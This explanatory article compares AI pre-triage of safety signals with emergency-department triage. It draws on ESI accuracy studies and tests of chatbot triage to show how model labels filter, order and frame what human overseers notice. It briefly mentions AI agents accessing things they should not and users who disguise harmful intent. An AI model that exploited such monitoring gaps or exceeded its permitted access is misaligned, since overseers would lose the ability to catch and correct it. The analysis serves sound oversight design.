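# How AI pre-triage shapes what human overseers notice and escalate

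## From a safety signal to a human decision

Triage means sorting cases by urgency before anyone examines them fully. Hospitals triage patients, and companies that run AI systems triage signs of possible danger, such as a conversation in which a user seems to be planning an attack, or a log in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) seems to have accessed something it should not have. There are usually too many of these for people to read, so a model often reads them first and rates how serious each one looks, and people then decide what to do. This is *AI pre-triage*. The rating a case already has when a person first sees it is its *first-pass label*, whether a nurse or a model gave it. The *reviewer* is the person who then reads the case, and *escalation* means that the reviewer passes it to someone with more authority or expertise, or acts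 on it as serious.

The reviewer formally makes the final decision. But the first-pass label affects which cases reach the reviewer, how late they arrive and what the reviewer already believes about them, and the reviewer's actual influence depends on all three.

### Triage in an emergency department

In most American hospitals, a patient who walks into the emergency department meets a nurse before a doctor, and the nurse assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the scale in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it, while Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, the hospital group's account of its own research, reports that two-thirds of US hospitals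 do.

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. A patient who does, such as someone who has stopped breathing, gets level 1, and the questions end there. If the situation is high-risk, or the patient is confused or in severe pain or distress, the patient gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of hospital resource the visit will take. A prediction of none means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and may move the patient to a more urgent level if, for example, an adult's heart rate is above 100 or blood oxygen is under 92%.

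The nurse assigns levels 1 and 2 by judging danger, and levels 3 to 5 by forecasting the workload for patients the nurse already believes to be stable. The scale records both as a single digit, so someone who sees only the digit cannot recover the reasoning behind it.

The nurse has a few minutes for this, often while looking at what one emergency department director quoted by Kaiser Permanente calls "a sea of other people presenting for care". The index draws on vital signs, observation and questions about symptoms, but not on the medical history in the patient's electronic record. Some levels will be wrong. *Undertriage* means rating a case as less serious than it is, as when a patient with an early, dangerous infection gets a level 4 and waits three hours. *Overtriage* means rating a case as more serious than it is, as when a patient with a pulled chest muscle gets a level 2 and takes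 a bed that somebody else needed. Dana Sax, who led the Kaiser Permanente research, considers overtriage the better mistake, though it slows care and uses up resources.

Until a doctor or other provider has evaluated the patient, the nurse can change the triage level, and the Emergency Nurses Association wants a written record of what changed, why the level moved and what the nurse did about it. The handbook also warns against colleagues who press the nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. The level is supposed to describe the patient, but nurses had been fitting it to the number of free beds, which is partly why the 2023 edition cut wording from the algorithm. A company can easily make the same mistake with a model if it defines "severe" by how many cases its staff can read in a day, because the label then depends on staffing.

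### Safety signals and their labels

The cases in AI pre-triage are mostly text. Two large sources are users' conversations with chatbots and agent transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran, the pages it opened and what came back. Cases also include vulnerability reports from outsiders who believe they have found a security flaw in software. A company that receives many of these reports has to find the ones that describe dangerous flaws among the duplicates and mistakes.

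In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had had access to the internet. It first scanned them for signs such as web addresses, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-pass label that Claude gives to its own conversations with users. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused, and ends with a one-sentence explanation.

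### How a label filters, orders and frames

A first-pass label can affect whether a case reaches a person (*filtering*), when it does (*ordering*), and how the reviewer judges it (*framing*). In the assessment Zhang and colleagues describe, the yes-or-no answer about harm suits filtering and the priority score suits ordering. The kind of harm and the explanation could frame the case, because a reviewer may have them in mind when starting to read.

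Hospital triage does little filtering. Some departments send less urgent patients to a separate treatment area, but even level 5 patients still see a clinician. AI pre-triage can filter out nearly everything. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, about 98% went no further than the first scan. A waiting patient who turns grey or complains at the desk can also get a second look, but a stored transcript doesn't change in ways that would prompt one.

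The order in which people review cases matters to the extent that the harm is time-sensitive. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales set how long a patient can wait at each level, while the Emergency Severity Index sets no times and leaves the queue to the department. Safety signals vary widely in urgency. A security flaw that nobody has exploited may be able to wait a week, but a user's plan to hurt someone tonight cannot, because reading the conversation a day late may not help the person at risk. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

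Framing is the hardest of these effects to see, partly because it is also what makes labels useful. The handbook gives the example of a triage nurse who tells the charge nurse, "I need a bed for a level-1 patient." The charge nurse understands at once, without a detailed explanation, that the patient is unstable. This saves time, but the charge nurse then acts on a conclusion without having seen the evidence for it. Similarly, if a model's one-sentence explanation describes a conversation as a security student's homework, a reviewer who reads it first will probably read the attack code underneath as homework, and may be right to. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a paper on software that scores job applicants, raises the related worry that a single, highly aggregated score may draw people's attention away from the underlying data and leave them less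 able to check it.

Psychologists have separate terms for two things that can go wrong here. *Anchoring* is adjusting too little from a first piece of information in light of later evidence. A reviewer who sees a severity score of 2 out of 10 might record a 5 after reading a transcript they would otherwise have rated an 8. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated cue instead of searching and checking for oneself, as when a reviewer sees the 2, skims the opening lines and closes the case. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote an older definition that describes the cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as clinicians accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for evidence that would confirm it.

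Automation bias can cause *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows an automated suggestion that is wrong. The experiments in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* include both. Prescribers overlook a dangerous prescription when the software raises no alert, and they act on false alerts. A reviewer working through a queue of safety signals commits an omission error by missing a break-in that the model did not flag in a long transcript, and a commission error by suspending a novelist's account because the model rated a murder scene as a threat.

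People can also rely too little on a good aid, which researchers call *disuse*. A reviewer who re-reads every case from scratch, whatever its label, loses most of the time the label could have saved. A sensible reviewer would therefore move somewhat towards the label. Researchers usually measure this movement with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

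weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who starts at 8, sees a label of 2 and settles on 5 has moved three of a possible six points, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the label and 1 if they adopt it. Calculating the weight requires a first estimate made without the label. *Two-step review* provides one because the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the label and can revise it afterwards. In *blind review*, the reviewer cannot see the label at any point.

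### The chance that a severe case gets through

A severe case that depends on the queue has to clear three hurdles. The model's label has to send it forward, someone has to read it in time, and the reader has to escalate it. For a case that is truly severe,

P(escalated) = P(forwarded) × P(read in time, if forwarded) × P(escalated, if read in time)

Each probability applies only to the cases that cleared the previous hurdle, so the formula does not assume the hurdles are independent. The formula leaves out cases that come to light another way, such as through an outside tip.

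Suppose an AI filter forwards 90% of severe cases, reviewers get to 95% of those in time, and they escalate 80% of the cases they reach in time. These figures are invented and look quite generous, but reviewers would still escalate only 684 of 1,000 severe cases. Of the other 316, the filter would miss 100, reviewers would get to 45 too late, and they would see 171 in time but decide not to escalate them. A perfect filter would raise the share escalated from about 68% to only 76%. Keeping the same filter but raising the reviewers' escalation rate from 80% to 90% would do slightly better, at about 77%.

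Changing one of the three numbers can change the others. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for forwarding so that 98% of severe cases are forwarded. Many more harmless cases are forwarded too, so the queue grows and reviewers now reach only 80% of the severe ones in time. Even if reviewers judge as well as they did with fewer false alarms, the product is 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.63, which is worse than before.

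*Sensitivity* is the share of truly severe cases that the model rates severe. A model that rates 45 of 50 real attacks as severe has a sensitivity of 0.9. Sensitivity equals the chance that a severe case is forwarded only if the company forwards just the cases rated "severe". If it also forwards "moderate" cases, some attacks that the model underrated will still reach a person, but with the wrong label. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly severe, for example 10 conversations in 100,000. It isn't in the formula, which covers only severe cases, but it governs how many harmless cases surround them in the queue.

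Framing would show up in the escalation rate for those underrated cases. The 0.8 in the example is an average, which could arise if four-fifths of the severe cases that reviewers read carry a high label and reviewers escalate 90% of them, while the other fifth carry a low label and reviewers escalate 40%. The average is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The label does not necessarily cause the gap between 90% and 40%, because the cases that the model underrated may simply be harder for people too. Finding out how much of the gap the label causes requires showing the same case to comparable reviewers under different labels, or under none.

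### Four premises

The worry about AI pre-triage can be set out as an argument.

1. First-pass labels miss some severe cases.
2. Labels shift reviewers' judgement.
3. The harm falls most on rare severe cases.
4. Oversight of AI systems resembles emergency triage in the respects that matter.

If all four hold, people who oversee AI through a labelled queue will fail to escalate some of the worst cases, and they will correct fewer of the model's mistakes than they would by reading the cases without labels.

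Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since no classifier is perfect, but it leaves open how many severe cases are missed and of what kind. The argument depends more on the second premise. Without it, reviewers would independently check every case that reached them, and a wrong label would do harm only through filtering and delay. But a shift towards the label does harm only when the label is wrong and the reviewer would otherwise have been right, and it helps when the label is right and the reviewer would have missed the danger. The premise therefore needs evidence about wrong labels in particular, because an average over all labels could hide the harm. The third premise extends the argument beyond ordinary error rates, since a model may do well on the common kinds of severe case, and look good on average, while underrating a kind it has rarely encountered.

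One objection is that this argument holds pre-triage to the wrong standard. A team that can read only one case in a hundred, and picks cases at random without labels, will escalate at most 1% of the severe ones, compared with 68% in the example above. The objection seems right, so the four premises, even if true, are poor reasons to do without a model. They matter for deciding how to use one, specifically what the reviewer sees and when, and how many of the discarded cases someone should go back and read.

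The fourth premise, that the evidence from hospitals applies to AI, is the most open to doubt. Both settings have more cases than experts, and both pass a quick first judgement to someone who will act on it. But most patients want the triage nurse to find their illness, while some users of AI systems try to look harmless. Nurses differ, so one may notice what another would miss, whereas a single model that rates every case can make the same mistake every time. Hospitals also tend to discover their mistakes, because a patient wrongly rated level 4 may collapse or go to intensive care, and researchers can compare the recorded level with what happened. A conversation that a model wrongly rated harmless may leave no such trace, so undertriage is much easier to count in a hospital than in a company's queue.

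## Undertriage and overtriage in emergency departments

The largest count of wrong triage levels comes from Kaiser Permanente's 21 emergency departments in northern California. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 with the care patients went on to receive. By the paper's definitions, nurses got the level wrong in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%.

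Those two figures show that nurses lean heavily towards caution. Whether nurses also rarely miss seriously ill patients, as the figures suggest, depends on what counts as a wrong level and which patients are in the denominator.

### Working out the right level afterwards

Hospitals don't record a patient's true level, so Sax and colleagues determined it from what happened to the patient after triage. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a ranked list of interventions. The top rank covers lifesaving measures taken within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, and deaths in the department. The second rank includes the same measures taken later in the visit and certain emergency drugs. These two ranks are the *critical interventions* in the table below, which gives the rules for judging each level. "Resources" has the same meaning as in the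 index.

| Level the nurse assigned | Too low if the patient had | Too high if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (cannot be too low) | fewer than two resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | a top-rank intervention | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | more than one resource, any listed intervention or a hospital admission | no resources |
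| 5 | any resource, any listed intervention or a hospital admission | (cannot be too high) |

The rules are lenient about level 2. They count a level 2 rating as correct even if the patient had a blood test and an X-ray, was never in danger and went home. In a check on 200 records, clinicians who couldn't see the algorithm's results agreed with them 96% of the time. Most disagreements involved things that electronic records capture badly, such as pain and psychosocial problems.

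That agreement shows that the rules match how clinicians read a record after the visit, not that the nurse could have known at triage. *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), an appraisal of the children's version of this research by the emergency medicine podcast SGEM, raises the objection that a patient who gets sicker in the waiting room may have had the right level at the desk. The adult data contain a likely example. About half of the level 3 patients who counted as undertriaged because of a second-rank drug had received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and more than half of those were on insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues suggest that a level 2 rating might have brought them an earlier glucose check or something to eat, in which case the lower rating contributed to some of the emergencies that were later counted as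 evidence of undertriage.

Berkowitz, Morrison and colleagues (2022), in *Under-triage*, give some idea of how much hindsight matters. Pairs of nurses and physicians reviewed 267 charts of patients at a children's hospital in Washington whom nurses had rated 4 or 5 and doctors had then admitted. They judged that 127 of the patients (48%) should have been given a different level based on the information available at triage. In most of the other cases, the doctor had learned something new, the illness had progressed or the admission was a matter of local habit. The most common fault was failing to put together facts that the triage staff had or could have obtained, and several charts contained grossly abnormal vital signs whose importance nobody had noticed. The reviewers knew that every child had been admitted, so even 48% may be a little high.

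The measure is also flawed for overtriage, because the care a patient receives depends partly on the label. In Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, the triage researcher Jeremiah Hinson mentions studies suggesting that too high a level biases later clinicians and may lead them to overuse tests and hospital beds. An overrated patient who gets extra tests because of the rating will then look correctly rated. The definitions also leave much room for choice, which may help explain why earlier studies of the index put the error rate anywhere from 12% to 45%.

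### A third of the severe cases

Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of adults who had a critical intervention. This percentage is the index's sensitivity for severe illness. About a third of these patients waited with a level 3, 4 or 5. Sax and colleagues mention stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 who were in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

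A miss rate of 34% is compatible with an undertriage rate of 3.3% because severe patients are rare. Based on the study's figures, about 31 of every 1,000 visits involved a critical intervention. Nurses rated about 20 of those patients level 1 or 2 and about 11 lower, so these misses make up roughly 1% of all visits. The rest of the 3.3% consists of other errors, many of them minor, such as a level 4 for someone who turned out to need two resources. Even if nurses had missed all 31 severe patients, that would have been only about 3% of visits. An error rate calculated over all cases can therefore look good even when the label is useless for severe cases, especially if those cases are very rare.

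Trauma specialists avoid this problem by counting only the severely injured. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* cites a review in which prehospital triage tools for injured children had sensitivities between 49.1% and 87.3%, and subtracts these from 100% to get undertriage rates between 12.7% and 50.9%. By that definition, Kaiser's nurses undertriaged about 34% of severe adult cases, not 3.3%. The American College of Surgeons recommends a target of 5% for trauma. The comparison is loose, since a trauma team can see an injury and a triage nurse may have only a vague complaint to assess.

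The choice of denominator can also make the nurses look worse than they were. Of the patients who had a top-rank intervention, the nurses gave 60.9% a level that was too low. But most of those got level 2, one step below the top, and would have been near the front of the queue anyway. Only 14.1% of all patients who had a top-rank intervention got level 3, 4 or 5.

A Dutch comparison suggests that Kaiser's nurses were using one of the better scales, the Emergency Severity Index. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three scales across 696,518 visits. Patients in the "not urgent" category apparently accounted for 0.8% of in-hospital deaths under the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3% under the Manchester scale and 12.4% under the Netherlands Triage Standard. The paper calls these figures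 mortality, but they would be implausibly high as death rates among non-urgent patients. Some of the gap arises because the Dutch standard put 39% of patients in that category, while the Emergency Severity Index put only 13% there. All the data on the Emergency Severity Index came from a single hospital.

The argument about AI pre-triage began from the premise that first-pass labels miss some severe cases, and human labels miss many. Suppose that no nurse could have recognised half of the missed third at the desk, which is roughly what Berkowitz and colleagues' reviews would suggest if they carried over to adults. Nurses would still have missed about one in six of all severe cases despite seeing the patients in person and having the information to catch them. A model's miss rate should be compared with a figure like that, not with zero. This comparison doesn't show whether models miss the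 same kinds of case.

### Children and behavioural health

The same Kaiser group applied similar rules to about a million visits by children. According to *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. The overtriage figure is probably too high. The researchers couldn't reliably find simple procedures such as stitches in the records, so they left them out of the resource count. A child assigned level 4 because the nurse correctly expected only stitches would therefore count as overtriaged. An editorial quoted in The Hospitalist (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that the analysis left out pain. The undertriage figure is also uncertain. A later Kaiser analysis of what appear to be largely the same visits, described in Kaiser Permanente's *Current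 emergency room methods often overtriage children*, puts it at 4.3%, presumably using a different definition.

The results for mental health look almost identical, but mean something different. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department for Behavioral Health* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) covers visits by patients aged 5 to 17 to 15 emergency departments, most of them at children's hospitals. Of the 74,564 visits the researchers could classify, nurses rated 34.4% appropriately, overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%. The nurses were mostly following the index's handbook, which recommends a level 2 for anyone who is a danger to themselves or others, and 83.5% of the children in the study got one. The records did not capture that danger, however, so the researchers had to judge urgency from vital signs, alertness, pain, emergency drugs and resources.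 A suicidal teenager with a normal pulse who needed watching but no drugs would count as overtriaged, even though the nurse had followed the handbook. Safety signals at an AI company raise the same difficulty, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm if someone prevents the harm or it never happens.

### Which patients nurses underrate

Some patients are more likely to be undertriaged than others. In the adult study, patients taking insulin or a similar drug had a 30% higher risk of undertriage than comparable patients, and those who had recently been in intensive care had a 37% higher risk. Both warning signs were in the patient's medical history, which the index does not use. Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women.

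Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. The increase in both errors suggests that nurses were worse at telling severe from mild cases in this group, or that the later care was a poorer guide to how ill these patients had been. A stricter threshold alone would have raised undertriage and lowered overtriage. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern among Black children with behavioural symptoms, and a much stronger one among children aged 5 to 9, who may be less able to explain what is wrong. They also found higher odds of undertriage for Hispanic children and for families who preferred Spanish. For Hispanic and Black children, the undertriage gap appears only after adjustment for factors such as hospital and arrival time. The raw rates were 8.1% for Hispanic, 8.3% for Black and 8.5% for White children, so a hospital that checked only its raw rates would have missed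 the gap.

### What happens after a wrong level

The delay from undertriage was small for most adults. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 5.3 million visits and found that undertriaged severe patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones. Kaiser Permanente reports that they had no higher risk of death. This is the best evidence against worrying much about undertriage, at least in hospitals where every patient eventually sees a clinician. However, the study is observational, and patients whom nurses underrate probably look less ill on average, which could hide some harm even after statistical adjustment.

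An average over so many conditions can also hide the few in which minutes matter. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies: a major heart attack, bleeding around the brain, or a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Nurses gave a level 3 or lower to 16% of the heart attack patients, 30% of those with a torn aorta and 39% of those with bleeding around the brain. Heart attacks were by far the most common of the three. They were also the easiest to recognise, since 79% of those patients reported chest pain, compared with only about half of those with a torn aorta. Fewer than half of those with bleeding around the brain reported a headache.

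Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department before moving on to definitive care. Earlier studies put the death rate for one form of this condition at 0.5% to 2% per hour after symptoms begin. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer before blood pressure drugs were ordered, though it is less clear that those drugs help.

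For heart attacks, a wrong triage level made almost no difference. All 21 departments have a protocol under which triage nurses quickly arrange a heart tracing for patients with a possible heart attack, whatever their level, and the typical wait for the order was under 5 minutes whether or not the level was right. Because this quick test did not depend on the level, it made up for errors in triage. No equally quick test exists for the other two conditions.

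Undertriage is more dangerous when injuries are severe. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* reports undertriage rates of 33% or 43% in one regional trauma system, depending on how a severe case is defined, and links undertriage to more deaths within 24 hours.

### Why hospitals accept so much overtriage

The usual reason is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose that missing a severe case does *H* times as much harm as overrating a mild one, and that a patient has a probability *p* of being severe. A low rating then has an expected harm of *p* × *H*, and a high rating an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The high rating is the better choice whenever

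p > 1 ÷ (1 + H)

If missing a severe illness is 49 times as bad as overtriaging a patient, a high rating is justified whenever the chance of severe illness is above 2%. A nurse who gives a high rating to 100 patients, each with a 3% chance of severe illness, will overtriage about 97 of them even though every rating was justified. A high overtriage rate is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

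The harm of overtriage grows with the number of other patients rated high, but this reasoning treats it as fixed. Nearly 80% of Kaiser's adults had a level 1, 2 or 3. Moving all the level 3 patients up to level 2 would catch most of the missed severe cases, but it would also put about four-fifths of the department in the top two levels, so a high rating would do little to get a patient seen sooner. Sax and colleagues similarly argue that making sure nurses never underrate a possible torn artery or brain bleed would overwhelm the department. Undertriage rates varied threefold among the 21 departments and overtriage rates varied 2.5-fold, so hospitals don't seem to have settled on one balance between the two.

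Adults with minor problems who were rated as too urgent stayed 42 minutes longer than those whom nurses had rated correctly, and children stayed 36 minutes longer. These patients occupy beds in the main department when staff could have treated them in a fast-track area. Jennifer Hoffmann, who led the behavioural health study, told MindSite News in *When Kids Comes to the ER with Mental Health Needs* that overtriage can also pull staff away from other children who urgently need them.

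A less visible effect of overtriage is that people may stop believing high ratings. Per 1,000 adult visits at Kaiser, nurses gave about 181 patients a level 1 or 2, and about 20 of those patients had a critical intervention. The other 161 ratings were not all mistakes, because level 2 is for people who might be in danger, and ruling that out takes tests. Still, a doctor who sees only one in nine of these patients need a critical intervention has some reason to respond less quickly to the next one. Hoffmann and colleagues raise a related possibility that when most children with behavioural symptoms have the same level, staff may fall back on their own judgement, and therefore their biases, to decide whom to see first. In their data, the median wait for a clinician was 35 minutes at levels 1 and 2 and 40 minutes at levels 4 and 5, so the levels made little difference to the order in which patients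 were seen. These raw medians don't show that staff consciously ignored the ratings. The studies Hinson mentions suggest the opposite problem, that clinicians take a high level too seriously and order too much. Both could happen in the same department, if level 2 patients get more tests but aren't seen much sooner.

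## Why machine labels miss rare severe cases

Suppose a model labels 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are severe. Its sensitivity is 90%, well above the two-thirds that Kaiser Permanente's triage nurses reached, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. The reviewers' queue then has 10,089 conversations, including 90 severe cases, and the other 10 severe cases are among the 989,911 unflagged conversations.

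Only about 1 in 112 of the flagged cases is severe, so a reviewer who reads 50 a day finds one roughly every two days. There are 9,999 harmless conversations for every severe one, so a false-flag rate of 1% produces about 100 false flags for every severe conversation. If the rate fell to 0.1%, about 1 in 12 flagged cases would be severe. For half of them to be severe, the model could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless conversation in 11,000. Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of severe cases than real use does. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, half of the 50 test cases were emergencies. If half of all conversations were severe, about 99% of the pre-triage model's flags would be right.

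Severe cases are much harder to find among the conversations the model didn't flag. Before the model sorted the conversations, 1 in 10,000 was severe. Among the unflagged ones, about 1 in 99,000 is. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a miss, and would need to read about 66,000 for an even chance. Finding nothing after a week of browsing is therefore very weak evidence that the model missed nothing, so checking the unflagged cases takes planned sampling. Reviewers can't estimate the number of misses from the queue either, because it would look exactly the same if the model had missed 200 severe cases instead of 10.

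Overall accuracy, like the nurses' 3.3% undertriage rate, is a poor guide to whether rare severe cases are caught, because a model that never flagged anything would still be right 99.99% of the time.

The example also assumes that every severe case has the same 90% chance of being caught. A sensitivity of 90% could equally mean that the model catches all 90 cases of a familiar kind and misses all 10 of an unusual kind, in which case it would keep missing the unusual kind.

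### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing how it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variations, for a total of 960 responses, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a misleading opinion about how serious the problem was.

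The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each. Three physicians had already decided which levels were right. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The results for the first half were:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Responses with the right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
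| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

Errors clustered at the two extremes of urgency. The chatbot undertriaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It overtriaged in 83 of its 128 responses for patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

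The 52% figure is based on very little evidence. The four emergency vignettes cover only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Sixteen variations on one patient are also much less informative than sixteen different patients. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the chatbot missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

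In the study, ChatGPT Health caught every textbook emergency but missed one particular asthma attack 28 times out of 32. An average sensitivity hides this unevenness, and the study doesn't show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop.

### Naming a warning sign and dismissing it

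In the asthma case, one chatbot response described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then argued that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The response included the relevant warning sign but applied a standard of proof, even though triage is based on the risk of an emergency.

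Adding test results sometimes led the chatbot to rate an emergency as less urgent. It sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 variations that described only symptoms. When the message included blood results, it undertriaged 5 of 16, calling the condition "early" or "mild". Across all levels of urgency, test results raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because the chatbot overtriaged fewer patients with minor illnesses. Undertriage of emergencies was slightly more common with test results, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

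A starker example involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variations without test results but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests, although normal blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal.

Other chatbots have given similar explanations for misses. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The 23 responses that underrated an emergency often described the person as deteriorating badly, but justified a lower rating by citing the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence or another standard sign of an emergency. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating, but these explanations suggest that giving a model more information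 won't fix every miss.

Other people's opinions also affected ChatGPT Health's ratings. In the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels, Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements that were either reassuring, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious", or falsely alarming. The rating shifted in 13.3% of responses with these statements, compared with 3.3% without them. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed an added statement stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The statements had no significant effect on undertriage in the clear cases. In a safety queue, however, the reassurance may come from a user who is trying to hide something and can try several versions.

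### How much depends on the answer format

OpenAI had said that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026). A spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo responded that the study tested immediate triage decisions and that safety improvements were still coming. The objection about immediate decisions has some force, because the researchers made the chatbot pick a triage level from a single message, whereas in ordinary use it could ask the patient questions first.

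Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered by running the same 60 vignettes through six models other than ChatGPT Health. They used only the basic variation of each vignette, on which ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four. With the original prompt, the six models undertriaged in 17% of their responses to emergencies, and all of these errors involved the asthma patient described by symptoms alone. Undertriage rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, but it was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

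The 50% figure understates the quality of the free-text answers. Every answer counted as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale had no level for this advice, so the models scoring the answers recorded "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If the physician is right, most of the original 33 misses are debatable.

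Answer format can affect how often models miss emergencies, but not always in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency level in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could write freely. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 12 models on 527 cases with a clear correct level, found the opposite pattern. All 12 undertriaged more often, and overtriaged less often, in conversation than when they chose from a list. For Claude Opus 4.7, undertriage rose from 7% to 26%.

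These results make the 52% figure a poor estimate of the danger to someone chatting with ChatGPT Health. They are less reassuring about first-pass labels, because a model rating a stored conversation can't ask the patient to check their glucose and report back, and a queue sorted by a single rating has no way to mark a case as "urgent unless the next message explains it". A company that uses such ratings is using the same forced choice that Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticise as a test.

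### Newer models and the pull towards the middle

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the errors at both extremes to *central-tendency bias*, a tendency to rate towards the middle of a scale, and suggest that extreme cases may be underrepresented in the training data. Some of the pattern would appear even without bias, because a case at either end of the scale can only be misrated towards the middle.

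A model tuned to be close on average can also favor the middle levels, even though missing an emergency does much more harm than overrating a milder case. Suppose it gives a case a 40% chance of being an emergency, a 35% chance of belonging one level down and a 25% chance of belonging two levels down. "Emergency" is the most likely answer, but it would be off by an average of 0.85 of a level, compared with 0.65 for the next level down, so the model would choose the lower level. ChatGPT Health leaned downwards in this way, choosing the less urgent level 72.7% of the time when the physicians accepted either "emergency" or "within 24–48 hours".

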